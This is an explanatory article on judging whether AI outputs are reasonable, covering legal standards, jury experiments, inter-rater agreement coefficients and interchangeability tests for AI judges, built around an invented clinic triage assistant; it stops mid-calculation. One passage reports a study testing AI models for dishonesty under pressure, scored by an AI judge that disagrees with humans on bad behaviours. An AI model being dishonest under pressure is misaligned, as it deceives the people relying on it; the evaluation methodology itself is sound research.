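# How to evaluate whether an AI system's output is reasonable: reference panels, agreement between raters, and formal criteria

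## What does it mean to call an AI system's output reasonable?

People who evaluate AI systems call an output reasonable when competent observers of the same case would accept it, even if they would not have produced it themselves. This standard matters most for tasks without an answer key, such as judging how urgent a patient's message is or whether a driver left a cyclist enough room. Evaluators rely on human judgement for these tasks, so they must decide whose judgement counts and how to score an AI system when the humans disagree.

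Take an invented clinic whose AI assistant reads 100 messages from patients and sorts each into one of three categories: self-care, a doctor's appointment this week, or emergency. Five clinicians sort the same messages without seeing the assistant's answers or one another's. Each message is an item, meaning one case for judgement. Each clinician is a rater, and the five together form the reference panel, the group whose judgements serve as the standard. (A rater can also be a machine. A language model that rates outputs in place of a person goes by the name of AI judge.)

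One message is from a 34-year-old woman whose calf has been sore since a long flight two days ago. Three clinicians choose emergency care because the soreness might mean a blood clot. Two choose an appointment this week, and so does the assistant.

A scan the next day might or might not find a clot, but neither result would show which category was reasonable to choose from the message alone. Knowing the outcome also distorts people's judgement of the decision. *The Nature of Reasonableness* (Tobia, Hannikainen and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1996 experiment in which Susan and Gary LaBine asked mock jurors about therapists who had assessed how dangerous a patient was. Among jurors who learned that the patient later became violent, 24% found the therapist negligent, compared with 6% of those who learned that no violence followed and 9% of those who heard nothing about the outcome.

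### Four claims about one output

Someone who defends the assistant's answer to the woman with the sore calf might be claiming that it is correct, typical, acceptable, or well-reasoned, and each of these claims needs separate evidence.

A correct answer matches a fact that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. There may be no such fact about urgency, or none that anyone can check, so evaluators often create a substitute called a gold label, a single answer that they treat as correct for the item. They usually use the panel's majority answer, which would make the sore calf an emergency and the assistant's answer wrong. If five clinicians split two, two and one, there is no majority, and the evaluators may use adjudication, in which raters who disagree reach one recorded verdict.

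A typical answer is the one most people would give. The majority gold label records what is typical on this panel, and calling it correct adds an assumption that the votes do not support. The assistant's answer is not typical, because only two of the five clinicians share it.

An answer that a rater did not choose may still be acceptable. The acceptable range of an item is the set of answers that the chosen observers would accept, and it can hold more than one. A clinician who chose "emergency" might regard "doctor this week" as defensible and "self-care" as a clear mistake. This can't be seen from the clinicians' answers, because the format was forced choice, in which each rater must pick exactly one option. If the clinic had asked for response sets, which list all the options each rater considers reasonable, it might have found "doctor this week" in four sets out of five.

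Whether the answer is well-reasoned depends on how the assistant arrived at it. The assistant may have chosen the category because the message did not mention swelling or breathlessness, or because messages that mention travel were seldom urgent in its training data. A clinician would want only the first reason applied to the next patient, but an evaluator who sees only the category cannot tell which one the assistant used.

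### The legal sources of the idea

Courts have used a standard of reasonableness since the nineteenth century. In *Blyth v Birmingham Waterworks* (1856), an English court defined negligence as failing to do what a reasonable man would do, or doing what a prudent and reasonable man would not. The reasonable person is hypothetical. In American negligence cases, a jury usually decides what this person would have done, with little further guidance from the judge.

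There is an old dispute over whether the reasonable person standard describes how people behave or prescribes how they ought to behave. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a case about tugboats that went to sea without working radios, the American judge Learned Hand accepted that reasonable prudence is usually the same as common prudence, but not always, since a whole trade may be slow to adopt an available safeguard. Fifteen years later, in *United States v. Carroll Towing*, he gave the best-known statement of the prescriptive view, now called the Hand Formula. Let B be the burden of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss if the harm occurs. Omitting the precaution is negligent when B < PL. Under this formula, a reasonable person takes a precaution that costs $25,000 and prevents an expected loss of $50,000, even if nobody else in the trade does.

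The UK Supreme Court went further than Hand in *Healthcare at Home* (2014). It held that the reasonable person is a standard the court applies, so a party cannot prove what that person would have done by calling witnesses, even if those witnesses are shown to be reasonable. By this reasoning, the answers of the five clinicians on the reference panel are evidence only about those clinicians, and someone else still has to set the standard. Defenders of panels have to answer this objection, as well as the related one that defining the reasonable as what reasonable people accept is circular.

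In Canadian administrative law, more than one decision can be reasonable. A court reviewing the decision of a tribunal or an official does not ordinarily ask what it would have decided itself. In *Dunsmuir v New Brunswick* (2008), the Supreme Court of Canada held that a reasonable decision falls within "a range of possible, acceptable outcomes" that the facts and the law can support. In *Canada v Vavilov* (2019), the same court put more weight on the reasons. When officials have a duty to give reasons, their decision fails review if those reasons do not justify it, even if other reasons could have. The court kept a stricter review for correctness for a few kinds of question, including constitutional ones. Canadian judges thus distinguish three of the claims that people make about AI outputs. They ask whether a decision is correct only where the law demands a single answer, and otherwise ask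 whether it is acceptable and well reasoned.

The legal idea of reasonableness has only recently been applied to AI. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, a 2024 paper by Sunayana Rane, proposes that the legal standard could guide the behaviour researchers develop and stress-test in models. That same year, the British parliament passed a law on self-driving vehicles that compares them with careful and competent human drivers. Applying the standard to AI also brings in the dispute about what counts as reasonable, on which there is now experimental evidence.

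### What ordinary people mean by the word

In *The Empirical Reasonable Person*, Jaeger (2021) asked people recruited online in the United States to act as jurors. In the first experiment, 99 participants each decided four cases in which a company had skipped a precaution and someone got hurt. In one case, a haulage firm had bought ordinary chemical trucks instead of trucks with reinforced sides. Jaeger varied custom by telling participants that either 10% or 90% of others in the firm's position would have bought the safer trucks. Participants also learned that the safer trucks cost either $25,000 or $75,000 extra and were expected to save society $50,000, so buying them was cost-justified under the Hand Formula only at the lower price.

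Custom affected the verdicts, but cost had no clear effect. Participants found the defendant negligent in 77% of cases when nearly everyone else would have taken the precaution, and in 49% when few would have. A second experiment, with 111 people and a much wider gap between costs and benefits, gave the same pattern. Across both, participants found negligence in 66.5% of cases where the precaution was worth its cost and 63.3% where it was not, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Two smaller experiments, with 60 and 53 participants, left out the cost information and varied custom over five levels from 0% to 90%. The last one also replaced the companies with individuals who had misheard, forgotten or reacted too slowly. Custom again had an effect in both, and findings of negligence seemed to rise fairly steadily with the share of people who would have acted more safely, with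 no clear jump at 50%.

Custom explained only some of the verdicts, though. In the first experiment, 42% of participants found the company negligent even when its conduct was both customary and economically justified. Only 19 of the 99 followed custom alone in their verdicts, and five followed cost alone. Jaeger also warns that finding no effect of cost does not prove that cost never matters, a caution that turned out to be justified.

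Four years later, Jaeger published five more experiments, with 1,046 participants, in *The Hand Formula's Unequal Inputs*. The cases now gave figures for B, P and L and left out custom. In the first experiment, a farmer named Dylan chose the cheaper of two farming methods, which exposed a neighbour's barn to the risk of a landslide. The safer method cost either $6 or $100,000 more, the chance of a landslide was 0.2% or 20%, and the barn was worth $4,000 or $400,000. The expected loss therefore ranged from $8 to $80,000, so the low cost was below all the expected losses and the high cost was above them all. If people reason by the Hand Formula alone, only the cost of the safer method should change their verdict. Any effect of P or L shows that they also respond to the risk itself.

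Each participant saw one version of one case and rated the defendant's negligence from one to eight. Probability of harm raised the ratings in all five experiments, and cost-justification affected them in four. Severity had a significant effect in only one of the three experiments that varied it separately from probability. The fifth experiment spelled out the sums and stated which method cost-benefit analysis favoured, to rule out the possibility that participants were having trouble with the arithmetic. The average rating was 4.08 when the safer method was expensive and a landslide was unlikely. It was 5.82 or above in every other combination, including the one in which a landslide was likely but the stated analysis favoured Dylan's choice.

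So the two articles conflict on whether cost matters. Jaeger suggests that in the 2021 experiments, information about what others do overwhelmed the effect of cost. A 2022 experiment by Choshen-Hillel, Guttel and Harel fits this account. Its participants, who were told nothing about custom, were more ready to condemn a farmer for spraying trees when the expected damage to the neighbours exceeded the benefit. But neither of Jaeger's articles compared the same cases with and without the sentence about custom, so the explanation is still a conjecture, and other differences between the experiments could also explain the conflict. The later experiments deliberately used extreme contrasts, with one precaution more than 16,000 times as expensive as the other, and some participants may simply have felt that anyone should spend $6 on safety. Also, all the defendants in the 2021 experiments on cost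 were companies, and the only later experiment that found no effect of cost was also the only one with a company as the defendant. People may excuse an individual, but not a company, for avoiding a large expense.

Tobia and colleagues raise a different objection to the 2021 result. Participants were told that negligence is "the lack of ordinary care", which invites them to think about custom, though Tobia and colleagues concede that real jury instructions use the same language. They also cite Jaeger's pilot work, in which a small class of students taking a joint degree in law and economics almost unanimously applied the cost-benefit standard to the materials of the first experiment. Training changed what counted as reasonable, which is a reason to expect a panel's verdicts to depend on who is on it.

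In their own study, Tobia and colleagues looked for a pattern that holds across countries. They asked 2,351 people in ten countries 33 questions about quantities, such as how many hours' notice a landlord gives before entering a flat, or how many weeks a person waits for a criminal trial. They randomly assigned each participant to estimate the average, the ideal or the legally reasonable quantity. In Germany, the median answers for the landlord's notice were 36 hours for the average, 55 for the ideal and 48 for the reasonable quantity. For loud events per year at a sports field near houses, Italians gave 30 as the average, 12 as the ideal and 20 as reasonable, while Americans gave 12, 6 and 10. The numbers differed a good deal between countries, but in nine of the ten, the reasonable figure lay between the average and the ideal, or equalled one of them, on 85% to 100% of the questions.

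India was the exception, at 30%. Some of the Indian answers are odd (the ideal share of bullied schoolchildren was higher than the average share), which is at least as much evidence of a problem with the translation or the sample as of a different concept. The results also call for caution because most of the countries are European and recruitment ranged from paid survey panels to word of mouth. Counting ties as successes also makes the result look stronger. If only strictly intermediate figures count, the pattern still holds for more than half the questions in eight countries, but Lithuania drops from 100% to 48.5% and India to zero.

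Together with Jaeger's experiments, these results suggest that lay people judge what is reasonable by considering both what others do and what would be good, with no single factor deciding the judgement. Lawyers seem to agree. Tobia and colleagues report a survey of more than 600 American law professors in which 84% favoured letting custom inform judgements of reasonableness, 70% favoured what is good or fair, and 40% favoured efficiency. A test that counts how often an AI system gives the typical answer therefore covers only part of what "reasonable" means.

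The clinic can draw two more specific lessons, though both are inferences from lay jurors to clinicians. First, if raters respond strongly to the probability of harm and weakly to its severity, a panel may be too forgiving of an assistant that misses rare but dangerous conditions, such as a clot after a flight. Second, Tobia and colleagues asked for the reasonable amount, and they point out that their study does not show how far conduct must depart from that amount before people call it unreasonable. Testing the assistant requires that boundary, so the clinic will have to ask its raters for it directly.

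Whoever designs the test must also decide whose position the reasonable clinician is in. In *How to make a reasonable person* (2026), Wu, Zhang and Gerstenberg showed people fictional legal cases and asked which features of the defendant a reasonable person in the same situation would share. Participants kept 59% of the features, and how normal a feature seemed best predicted whether they kept it. When asked which features a reasonable person would not share, they picked only 6%, almost all of them things the defendant had done. People therefore appear to imagine a reasonable person by starting with the actual defendant and correcting the abnormal conduct. An AI assistant offers no such starting point, so the designer must say whether the imagined clinician has only the text of the message, as the assistant does, or can also open the patient's record and phone her.

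### Three kinds of test

Evaluators turn these ideas into measurements in three main ways. One is to compare the AI system's outputs with the panel's verdict. The clinic uses the panel's verdict on each of the 100 messages as the gold label and counts the outputs that match, say 80. This number is easy to report, but the calf message, on which the clinicians split three to two, counts the same as a message on which all five agreed.

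Another kind of test compares how much the AI system disagrees with the raters to how much the raters disagree with each other. It uses inter-rater agreement, the extent to which raters who judge the same items independently give the same answers. Evaluators often convert this into chance-corrected agreement by subtracting the agreement they would expect if raters answered independently at random. Suppose that two clinicians from the panel agree with each other on 78 messages on average, and that the assistant agrees with a single clinician on 76. The assistant is interchangeable with a clinician if replacing one clinician with it would not increase disagreement by more than a set margin, so whether the gap is small enough depends on that margin. High agreement is evidence of reliability, which is whether repeated or parallel ratings agree. But five clinicians with the same blind spot could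 agree perfectly, so high agreement does not establish validity, which is whether the ratings measure what they are meant to measure.

The remaining approach uses formal criteria, which are explicit rules or calculations that anyone can apply without asking for an opinion on the case. The clinic might require that changing only the patient's name never changes the category, or that every message reporting both chest pain and breathlessness goes to emergency. A program can check the assistant against both rules overnight, on thousands of messages that no clinician has read, but a person still has to decide which rules are right.

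## How is agreement between raters measured?

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. Suppose two clinicians at the clinic read 100 messages and decide whether each one is an emergency. Both say yes to 40 messages and both say no to another 40. They disagree on the remaining 20, and each says yes to ten of those. Their raw agreement is 80 out of 100, or 0.80.

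Percent agreement is hard to interpret because raters sometimes agree by chance. Two raters who chose at random between two categories would agree on about half the items, and with three categories they would agree on about a third. Zero is not a useful floor either, because raters who work independently will hardly ever disagree on every item, as Hayes and Krippendorff (2007) point out in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*. Statisticians have proposed many alternatives, and Hayes and Krippendorff cite a 1988 review that compared 43 measures for unordered categories. The common ones all correct for chance agreement, but they use different definitions of chance.

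### Kappa for two raters and for several

The American psychologist Jacob Cohen published the best-known coefficient, kappa, in 1960:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Kappa is (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe), where Po is the observed agreement between raters and Pe is the agreement expected by chance. The numerator is how far the raters' agreement exceeds chance, and the denominator is the most it could have exceeded chance. Kappa is 1 when the raters agree on everything, 0 when they agree no more often than expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

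Cohen calculated Pe as the agreement expected if each rater said yes as often as they actually did, but independently of the other rater. Each clinician said yes to 50 of the 100 messages. By chance, they would both say yes to a quarter of the messages (0.5 × 0.5) and both say no to another quarter, so Pe is 0.50. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

Kappa calculates chance agreement from each rater's own rate of saying yes, so it can rise when raters differ systematically. Suppose the first clinician said yes to all 20 disputed messages and the second said no. The first would now call 60 messages emergencies and the second 40. Pe would drop to 0.48 and kappa would rise to 0.62, although the two clinicians plainly have different thresholds. The effect is small here, but Hayes and Krippendorff consider it reason enough to reject kappa as a measure of reliability. Scott's pi, an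 older coefficient, avoids the problem by using the average of the two rates for both raters, and it stays at 0.60 in both cases.

In 1971, Joseph Fleiss extended Scott's pi to larger groups of raters, though his measure is called Fleiss' kappa. Observed agreement is the share of pairs of raters who agree, averaged over all items. On the message about the sore calf, the five clinicians form ten pairs. The three who chose "emergency" make three agreeing pairs and the two who chose "doctor this week" make one, so observed agreement for the message is 0.4. Chance agreement, Pe, is calculated from the whole panel's answers across all items. If 50% of those answers were "self-care", 35% "doctor this week" and 15% "emergency", Pe would be 0.5² + 0.35² + 0.15², or about 0.40.

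### Missing answers and ordered categories

Real panels have gaps, because someone falls ill or runs out of time. Their categories also often have an order, which Fleiss' kappa ignores. Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication researcher Klaus Krippendorff, can handle both. It starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Do / De

In the formula for alpha, Do is the disagreement the raters showed, and De is the disagreement expected from randomly redistributing all their answers among the items. For two clinicians and a yes-or-no question, alpha is Scott's pi with a small correction for sample size.

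*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives the procedure for incomplete data. A message that only three of the five clinicians read still contributes the three pairs they form, but a message with a single reader is excluded. For ordered scales, the evaluator weights each disagreement by its squared size. On an evenly spaced scale, a gap of one point has a weight of 1, a gap of two points 4, and a gap of four points 16.

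These weights can change the result a lot. Hayes and Krippendorff gave an example in which five observers read 40 newspaper articles about an election and rated how the challenger came across, on a four-step scale from sure loser to likely winner. Of the 200 possible ratings, 41 were missing. Alpha was 0.48 when every mismatch counted equally and 0.76 when the calculation took account of the order of the steps, because most mismatched ratings were only one step apart.

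The clinic's three categories are also ordered, so it could report the more flattering version. That version would treat "doctor this week" as a near miss for "emergency", which may be the most dangerous mistake on the scale for a patient with a blood clot. Evaluators should decide which version to report before they see the results.

### When emergencies are rare

In a real clinic, far fewer than half of the messages would be emergencies. Suppose the same two clinicians judge another 100 messages. They agree that five are emergencies and 75 are not, and they again disagree on 20, with each clinician calling a different ten of those emergencies.

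| | Balanced messages | Rare emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| Both say emergency | 40 | 5 |
| Both say not an emergency | 40 | 75 |
| Only the first says emergency | 10 | 10 |
| Only the second says emergency | 10 | 10 |
| Raw agreement | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Chance agreement for kappa | 0.50 | 0.745 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| Chance agreement for AC1 | 0.50 | 0.255 |
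| Gwet's AC1 | 0.60 | 0.73 |

Each clinician now says yes to 15 messages and no to 85. Two people who said no that often would agree on most messages without reading them, so Pe rises to 0.15² + 0.85² = 0.745. Agreement can then exceed chance by at most 1 − 0.745 = 0.255. The clinicians' agreement exceeds it by only 0.80 − 0.745 = 0.055, which is about 0.22 of that maximum.

The statistician Kilem Gwet regards this drop as a defect. *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) gives a more extreme case, in which two raters both said yes to 118 of 125 people and disagreed on the other seven. They agreed 94% of the time, yet Scott's pi was −0.03. Gwet proposed a different coefficient, AC1, which has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. Gwet assumes that raters know the answer to most items and guess only on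 some, so they can agree by luck only when at least one of them is guessing.

Gwet estimates the number of guesses from how evenly the answers are spread over the categories, because nobody can see which answers were guesses. If p is the average share of yes answers, the estimated share of items with a guess is 4p(1 − p). A guess between two options matches the other rater's answer half the time, so Pe is 2p(1 − p). With p = 0.15, Pe is 0.255 and AC1 is (0.80 − 0.255) / (1 − 0.255), or about 0.73. In the balanced table, the same formula implies that at least one rater guessed on every message, which is implausible for two clinicians who agreed on 80 of them.

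### Which figure to trust

The argument for AC1 is that raters should not look worse merely because the mix of cases has changed. Gwet shows that if each rater is equally accurate on both categories and the raters make mistakes independently, raw agreement does not depend on how common emergencies are. Two clinicians who were each right 89% of the time would produce the first column of the table if half the messages were true emergencies, and the second if about 5% were. Kappa would be almost two thirds lower in the second column, even though the clinicians were equally skilled in both. Xie (2013) also recommends AC1 over kappa for unordered categories.

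But the clinicians' answers would be much less useful in the second column. In the first column, about 44 of the 50 messages that each clinician called emergencies would be true emergencies. In the second, only about four of the 15 would be. Kappa falls, reflecting this loss of usefulness, but AC1 rises.

Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet’s AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen’s kappa*, show that AC1 can be high even when raters agree as little as their rates of saying yes allow. When two raters each say yes to 15% of the items, they can disagree on at most 30%, so their raw agreement is at least 0.70. If the clinicians were at that minimum and did not agree on a single emergency, kappa would be −0.18, but AC1 would still be 0.60, the same as in the balanced table. In Vach and Gerke's own example, raters who say yes 90% of the time and agree as little as possible have an AC1 of 0.76 and a kappa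 of −0.11. Vach and Gerke also object to Gwet's finding that AC1 is less biased than other coefficients, because Gwet compared all of them with a "true" value defined in the framework that produced AC1.

AC1 has another problem when used to test whether outputs are reasonable. Gwet's model assumes that every item has a correct category and that raters always choose it unless they are guessing, so two raters who are both certain can never disagree. Yet a cautious clinician and a relaxed one might both be quite sure about the sore calf and still choose different categories. For such a panel, kappa or alpha is the safer main figure, provided readers know how common each category was.

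Readers can judge for themselves if the evaluators also publish the four counts. In the second column, when one clinician says "emergency", the other agrees five times out of 15, compared with 75 times out of 85 for "not an emergency". The clinic mostly wants to know about the emergencies, and neither the 0.80 nor the 0.73 shows that its clinicians rarely agree on them. The counts also guard against a mistake in planning the test. If the clinic fills its sample with emergencies to have enough to study, it may get a kappa of 0.60 that does not carry over to its ordinary inbox.

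### Correlation is not agreement

Reports on AI judges often give a correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. Suppose a clinician rates the urgency of four messages as 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the assistant rates them 2, 3, 4 and 5. The correlation is perfect, but the two never agree. An assistant like this would send too many people to hospital.

In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested 24 AI models in scenarios that put them under pressure, for instance when honesty would be embarrassing. An AI judge, Claude Opus 4.5, scored the models' behaviour from one to five. To check the judge, Petrova and Burden had five people score each of 50 of the scenarios. The raters agreed with one another fairly well, with an alpha of 0.73. The judge's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.84 and differed from the human mean by 0.54 points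 on average. But when Petrova and Burden sorted the scores into pass, borderline and fail, the judge and the humans agreed on only 70% of the scenarios.

These results are compatible, because a half-point difference is enough to move a score from borderline to pass. The 70% matters most to readers of the published ranking, which reports the share of scenarios each model passed. It may understate agreement, because 30 of the 50 scenarios had judge scores of 3 or 4, at or just below the pass mark of 4, but it also includes the agreement expected by chance. The single alpha for the human raters does not show the large difference between easy and hard cases. The raters' scores had a standard deviation of 0.33 points on failures and 1.01 on borderline cases.

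Petrova and Burden also report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.978. Here it measures whether models that score well on one kind of behaviour also score well on the others, not whether raters agree. Hayes and Krippendorff warn against using Cronbach's alpha to measure agreement, because it can be high when raters rank items consistently but give them quite different scores.

Two measures of agreement can give very different results for the same scores. In *TO-Agents*, Stewart, Chen and Ahmed (2026) built a group of AI agents that redesign an object, such as a phone stand, until it looks more like a branching tree. An AI judge scores each design from one to five. Four people each scored the same 50 phone-stand designs, which gave 200 pairs of human and AI scores. The two scores were within one point in 72% of the pairs, but kappa was only 0.138.

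Unweighted kappa gives no credit for near misses, so a 3 against a 4 counts the same as a 1 against a 5. This is a severe standard for a matter of taste. Only 32% of the pairs matched exactly, and the kappa formula implies that chance would have produced about 21%. Counting scores "within one point" as agreement, however, is very lenient on a five-point scale, because a judge that gave every design a 3 would be within one point of every human score except the 1s and 5s.

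Something similar happened when Stewart and colleagues repeated the exercise with 50 beam designs. The judge gave 89% of its scores between 2 and 4, and 68% of the paired scores were within one point of each other. But only 20% matched exactly, which is less than expected by chance, and kappa was −0.062. The average scores were almost identical (3.00 for the judge and 2.97 for the humans), so comparing averages would not have revealed the problem.

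Stewart and colleagues found that, for the phone stands, the judge agreed with each human less than any two humans agreed with each other. Kappa ranged from 0.24 to 0.58 between pairs of humans, and from 0.12 to 0.16 between a human and the judge. The ranges do not overlap for the beams either. The paper still concludes that the judge might serve as a fifth rater for the phone stands, and that its scores are a useful guide for the agents because they follow the human averages. But the agents start each revision from the design with the highest score so far, so they depend on the judge's scores for individual designs as well as its averages.

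### Where the labels come from

Many reports describe their coefficient with a word such as "substantial". The words come from a 1977 article by the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch, who divided kappa into bands: slight up to 0.20, fair up to 0.40, moderate up to 0.60, substantial up to 0.80, and almost perfect above that. They did not base the bands on evidence about how much disagreement does harm. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged the divisions were arbitrary but recommended them as a useful guideline.

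The labels become misleading when people apply them to coefficients other than kappa. In the clinic's second table, agreement is "fair" by kappa and "substantial" by AC1. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013) reports a similar gap in real diagnoses of personality disorders, where one pair of raters had a kappa of 0.565 ("moderate") and an AC1 of 0.757 ("substantial"). Vach and Gerke argue against using the Landis and Koch labels for AC1 at all, because AC1 is nearly always larger than kappa.

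Another conventional threshold, 0.8, came from content analysis, in which researchers code texts such as newspaper articles. Reidsma and Carletta (2008) questioned whether it suits computational linguistics, where researchers use coded data for purposes quite different from those of 1970s content analysts, who wanted to correlate two variables. Petrova and Burden's alpha of 0.73 is below this threshold but would be "substantial" on the Landis and Koch scale.

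Hayes and Krippendorff prefer to set the minimum by how much unreliability the use of the data can tolerate. They also estimate the probability that the true value falls below that minimum. For the newspaper articles, alpha was 0.76, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.71 to 0.81. The probability that the true value was below 0.70 was about 1%, and the probability that it was below 0.80 was about 95%. The ratings would therefore be good enough for a use that requires 0.70, but almost certainly not for one that requires 0.80. A clinic could accept a lower minimum from its panel for ranking two assistants than for deciding whether an assistant may tell patients to stay at home.

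### What agreement leaves open

Correcting for chance accounts for lucky agreement but not for mistakes the raters share, so even a high alpha is evidence that the ratings are reliable, not that they are valid. The best evidence of validity would be a comparison with a trusted standard. In a guide to the text-analysis program ATLAS.ti, Krippendorff explains that researchers settle for reliability because such a standard is rarely available, and if it were, there would be little need for raters. The clinic can still look for indirect evidence of validity, even though a scan cannot show whether one answer was reasonable. If patients whom the panel assigned to self-care keep ending up in hospital, something is wrong with the panel's judgement.

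Raters can also agree on a verdict but disagree on the reasons for it. Petrova and Burden gave the human raters and the AI judge lists of good and bad behaviours and asked which ones they had seen. They measured the overlap with an F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for none. The score was 0.69 for the good behaviours and only 0.11 for the bad ones. They suggest that ambiguous definitions or the rating interface may partly explain the disagreement. Until the cause is known, the judge's scores are better evidence of whether a model failed than of what it did wrong.

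Low agreement is just as ambiguous. One clinician may take "emergency" to mean an ambulance and another to mean an appointment today, in which case the instructions are unclear. Some raters may be tired or careless. Or the clinicians may understand the task but disagree about how much risk to a patient is acceptable. A coefficient of 0.22 could result from any of these problems, and each has a different remedy.

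The pattern of disagreement can suggest its cause. In *Systematic and Random Disagreement and the Reliability of Nominal Data* (2008), Krippendorff developed separate measures for disagreements that follow a pattern and those that do not. If the same clinician called all 20 disputed cases emergencies, that clinician probably has a lower threshold or read the instructions differently. If each clinician called ten of them emergencies, carelessness is more plausible, though two careful people who worry about different symptoms could produce the same split.

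The clinic can check for careless rating by including some messages twice, because a careless rater will often rate the same message differently the second time. It can also rewrite the definition of "emergency" and repeat the test on new messages. If each clinician is consistent but they still disagree under clear instructions, they probably differ in judgment, and the message may have more than one acceptable answer.

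All these coefficients describe a group of raters, so a high value is only weak evidence that any one member agrees with the rest. If the clinic adds its assistant to the panel as a sixth rater, ten of the 15 pairs still consist of two clinicians, so alpha could remain fairly high even if the assistant agreed with nobody. To learn whether the assistant could take a clinician's place, the clinic has to compare agreement in the five pairs that include the assistant with agreement in the other ten.

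## Does the AI disagree with people more than they disagree with each other?

In the invented clinic, the assistant agrees with a single clinician on 76 of the 100 messages, while the clinicians agree with one another on an average of 78. The assistant could not have matched every clinician on all 100 because the clinicians sometimes disagree, so it is fairer to compare its disagreement with theirs than to expect perfect agreement. Researchers in radiology and language technology have turned this comparison into formal tests, which differ mainly in how much extra disagreement they allow and what the evaluator has to prove.

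### Interchangeability in medical imaging

Radiologists often want to replace one kind of scan with a quicker one, but have no independent way to establish what is wrong with the patient. Omoumi and Obuchowski (2021), in *How to show that a new imaging method can replace a standard*, discuss four studies that all concluded that doctors could leave out part of the usual spine MRI, and criticise the methods of three. One study found no significant difference between the numbers of abnormalities seen with the old and new protocols, but it compared totals rather than individual patients and had little power to detect small but important differences. Another treated the old protocol's results as correct. That usually exaggerates the new protocol's accuracy, because both tend to make the same errors, and it also counts the old protocol's errors against the new one. A third measured agreement between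 the protocols, with kappa as low as 0.39 on some features, but did not report how often a radiologist reading the same scan twice would disagree with himself.

The fourth study tested interchangeability. Its investigators measured how well readers of the current scan agreed with one another, and then how well readings of the new scan agreed with readings of the current one. For numerical readings, Nancy Obuchowski and colleagues published an index in 2014 that makes the same comparison. With an AI system in place of the new scan, it becomes:

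γ = E(AI − reader)² − E(reader − another reader)²

E stands for the average over cases and readers. If γ is zero, the AI system differs from the readers as much as they differ from one another, and if γ is positive, it differs more.

For the message about the sore calf, let self-care be 1, "doctor this week" 2 and emergency 3. The assistant's answer, 2, is one step away from three clinicians' answers and matches the other two, so its average squared difference from them is 0.6. Six of the ten pairs of clinicians are also one step apart, so the average squared difference between clinicians is also 0.6, and the message adds nothing to γ. An answer of "emergency" would have contributed −0.2, and "self-care" 2.2.

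The clinic then averages these differences over all 100 messages and compares the result with a margin, the largest γ it will tolerate. Omoumi and Obuchowski stress that investigators must set the margin in advance and collect enough cases to test it. Suppose the margin is 0.05 and the clinic estimates γ at 0.04, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.10. The interval includes zero, so a conventional test would find no significant difference between the assistant and a clinician. But the interval also extends to 0.10, twice the margin, so the clinic has not shown that any difference is small enough. To show that, the whole interval would have to lie below 0.05.

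Staff at the US Food and Drug Administration have adapted the index to segmentation, the task of tracing the outline of an organ or tumour on a scan. Outlines can't be subtracted from one another like numbers, so *Statistical Testing of Overlap-Based Performance* (Hu, Sahiner and colleagues, 2025) replaces the squared difference with one minus the Dice coefficient, which is 1 when two outlines cover the same area and 0 when they do not overlap. For each image, the researchers average the dissimilarity between the AI system and each expert, then subtract the average dissimilarity between experts. *Generalized Statistical Testing of Interchangeability in Performance* (Hu, Sahiner and colleagues, 2026) does the same with the Hausdorff distance, which is roughly the furthest that one outline strays from the other. In some of the researchers' simulations, one measure often missed a disagreement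 that the other detected, so they suggest using both.

However, both papers test for a difference without setting a margin. The 2025 paper warns that an interval containing zero does not mean that the AI system and the experts are the same. In the 2026 paper's simulations, which used two to nine readers and 100 to 500 images, the method missed real disagreements less often as the number of readers or images grew. A manufacturer who tests on few images is therefore more likely to find nothing wrong. Hu and colleagues say that the method missed more than a fifth of disagreements only when the disagreements were negligible, such as 0.01 on the Dice scale. They may well be right, but calling a disagreement negligible is a judgement about how much difference matters, and a margin would have recorded that judgement before the test.

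### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) introduces a test for language models that label texts or images or rate other models' answers. The test requires at least three human raters and usually 50 to 100 items. The evaluator leaves out one human at a time and checks whether the AI system or that person is closer to the remaining humans.

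Suppose only three clinicians, Adams, Brown and Chen, sort the 100 messages. For the message about the sore calf, Adams and Brown choose "emergency", while Chen and the assistant choose "doctor this week". When the evaluator leaves out Adams, the assistant matches one of the remaining two clinicians (Chen) and Adams matches the other (Brown), so both score 0.5. The same happens when the evaluator leaves out Brown. When the evaluator leaves out Chen, both remaining clinicians say "emergency", so the assistant and Chen both score zero. For numerical ratings, the evaluator measures the distance between ratings instead of counting exact matches.

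Repeating this for every message gives two figures for each clinician: the share of messages on which the assistant did at least as well as the clinician, and the share on which the clinician did at least as well as the assistant. Calderon and colleagues call these advantage probabilities, and ties count towards both. If, against each of the three clinicians, the assistant does better on 15 messages, ties on 70 and does worse on 15, both probabilities are 0.85 for each clinician.

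The assistant seems to be exactly as good as a clinician, but 100 messages are only a sample. The test therefore asks for evidence that the assistant's true advantage probability is higher than the clinician's minus an allowance, ε. With ε = 0.10, the clinician could be closer on up to ten more messages in every hundred than the assistant is. To run the test, the evaluator scores each message 1 if the clinician was closer, −1 if the assistant was closer and 0 for a tie. The scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.55, so:

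t = (0 − 0.10) / (0.55 / √100) ≈ −1.82

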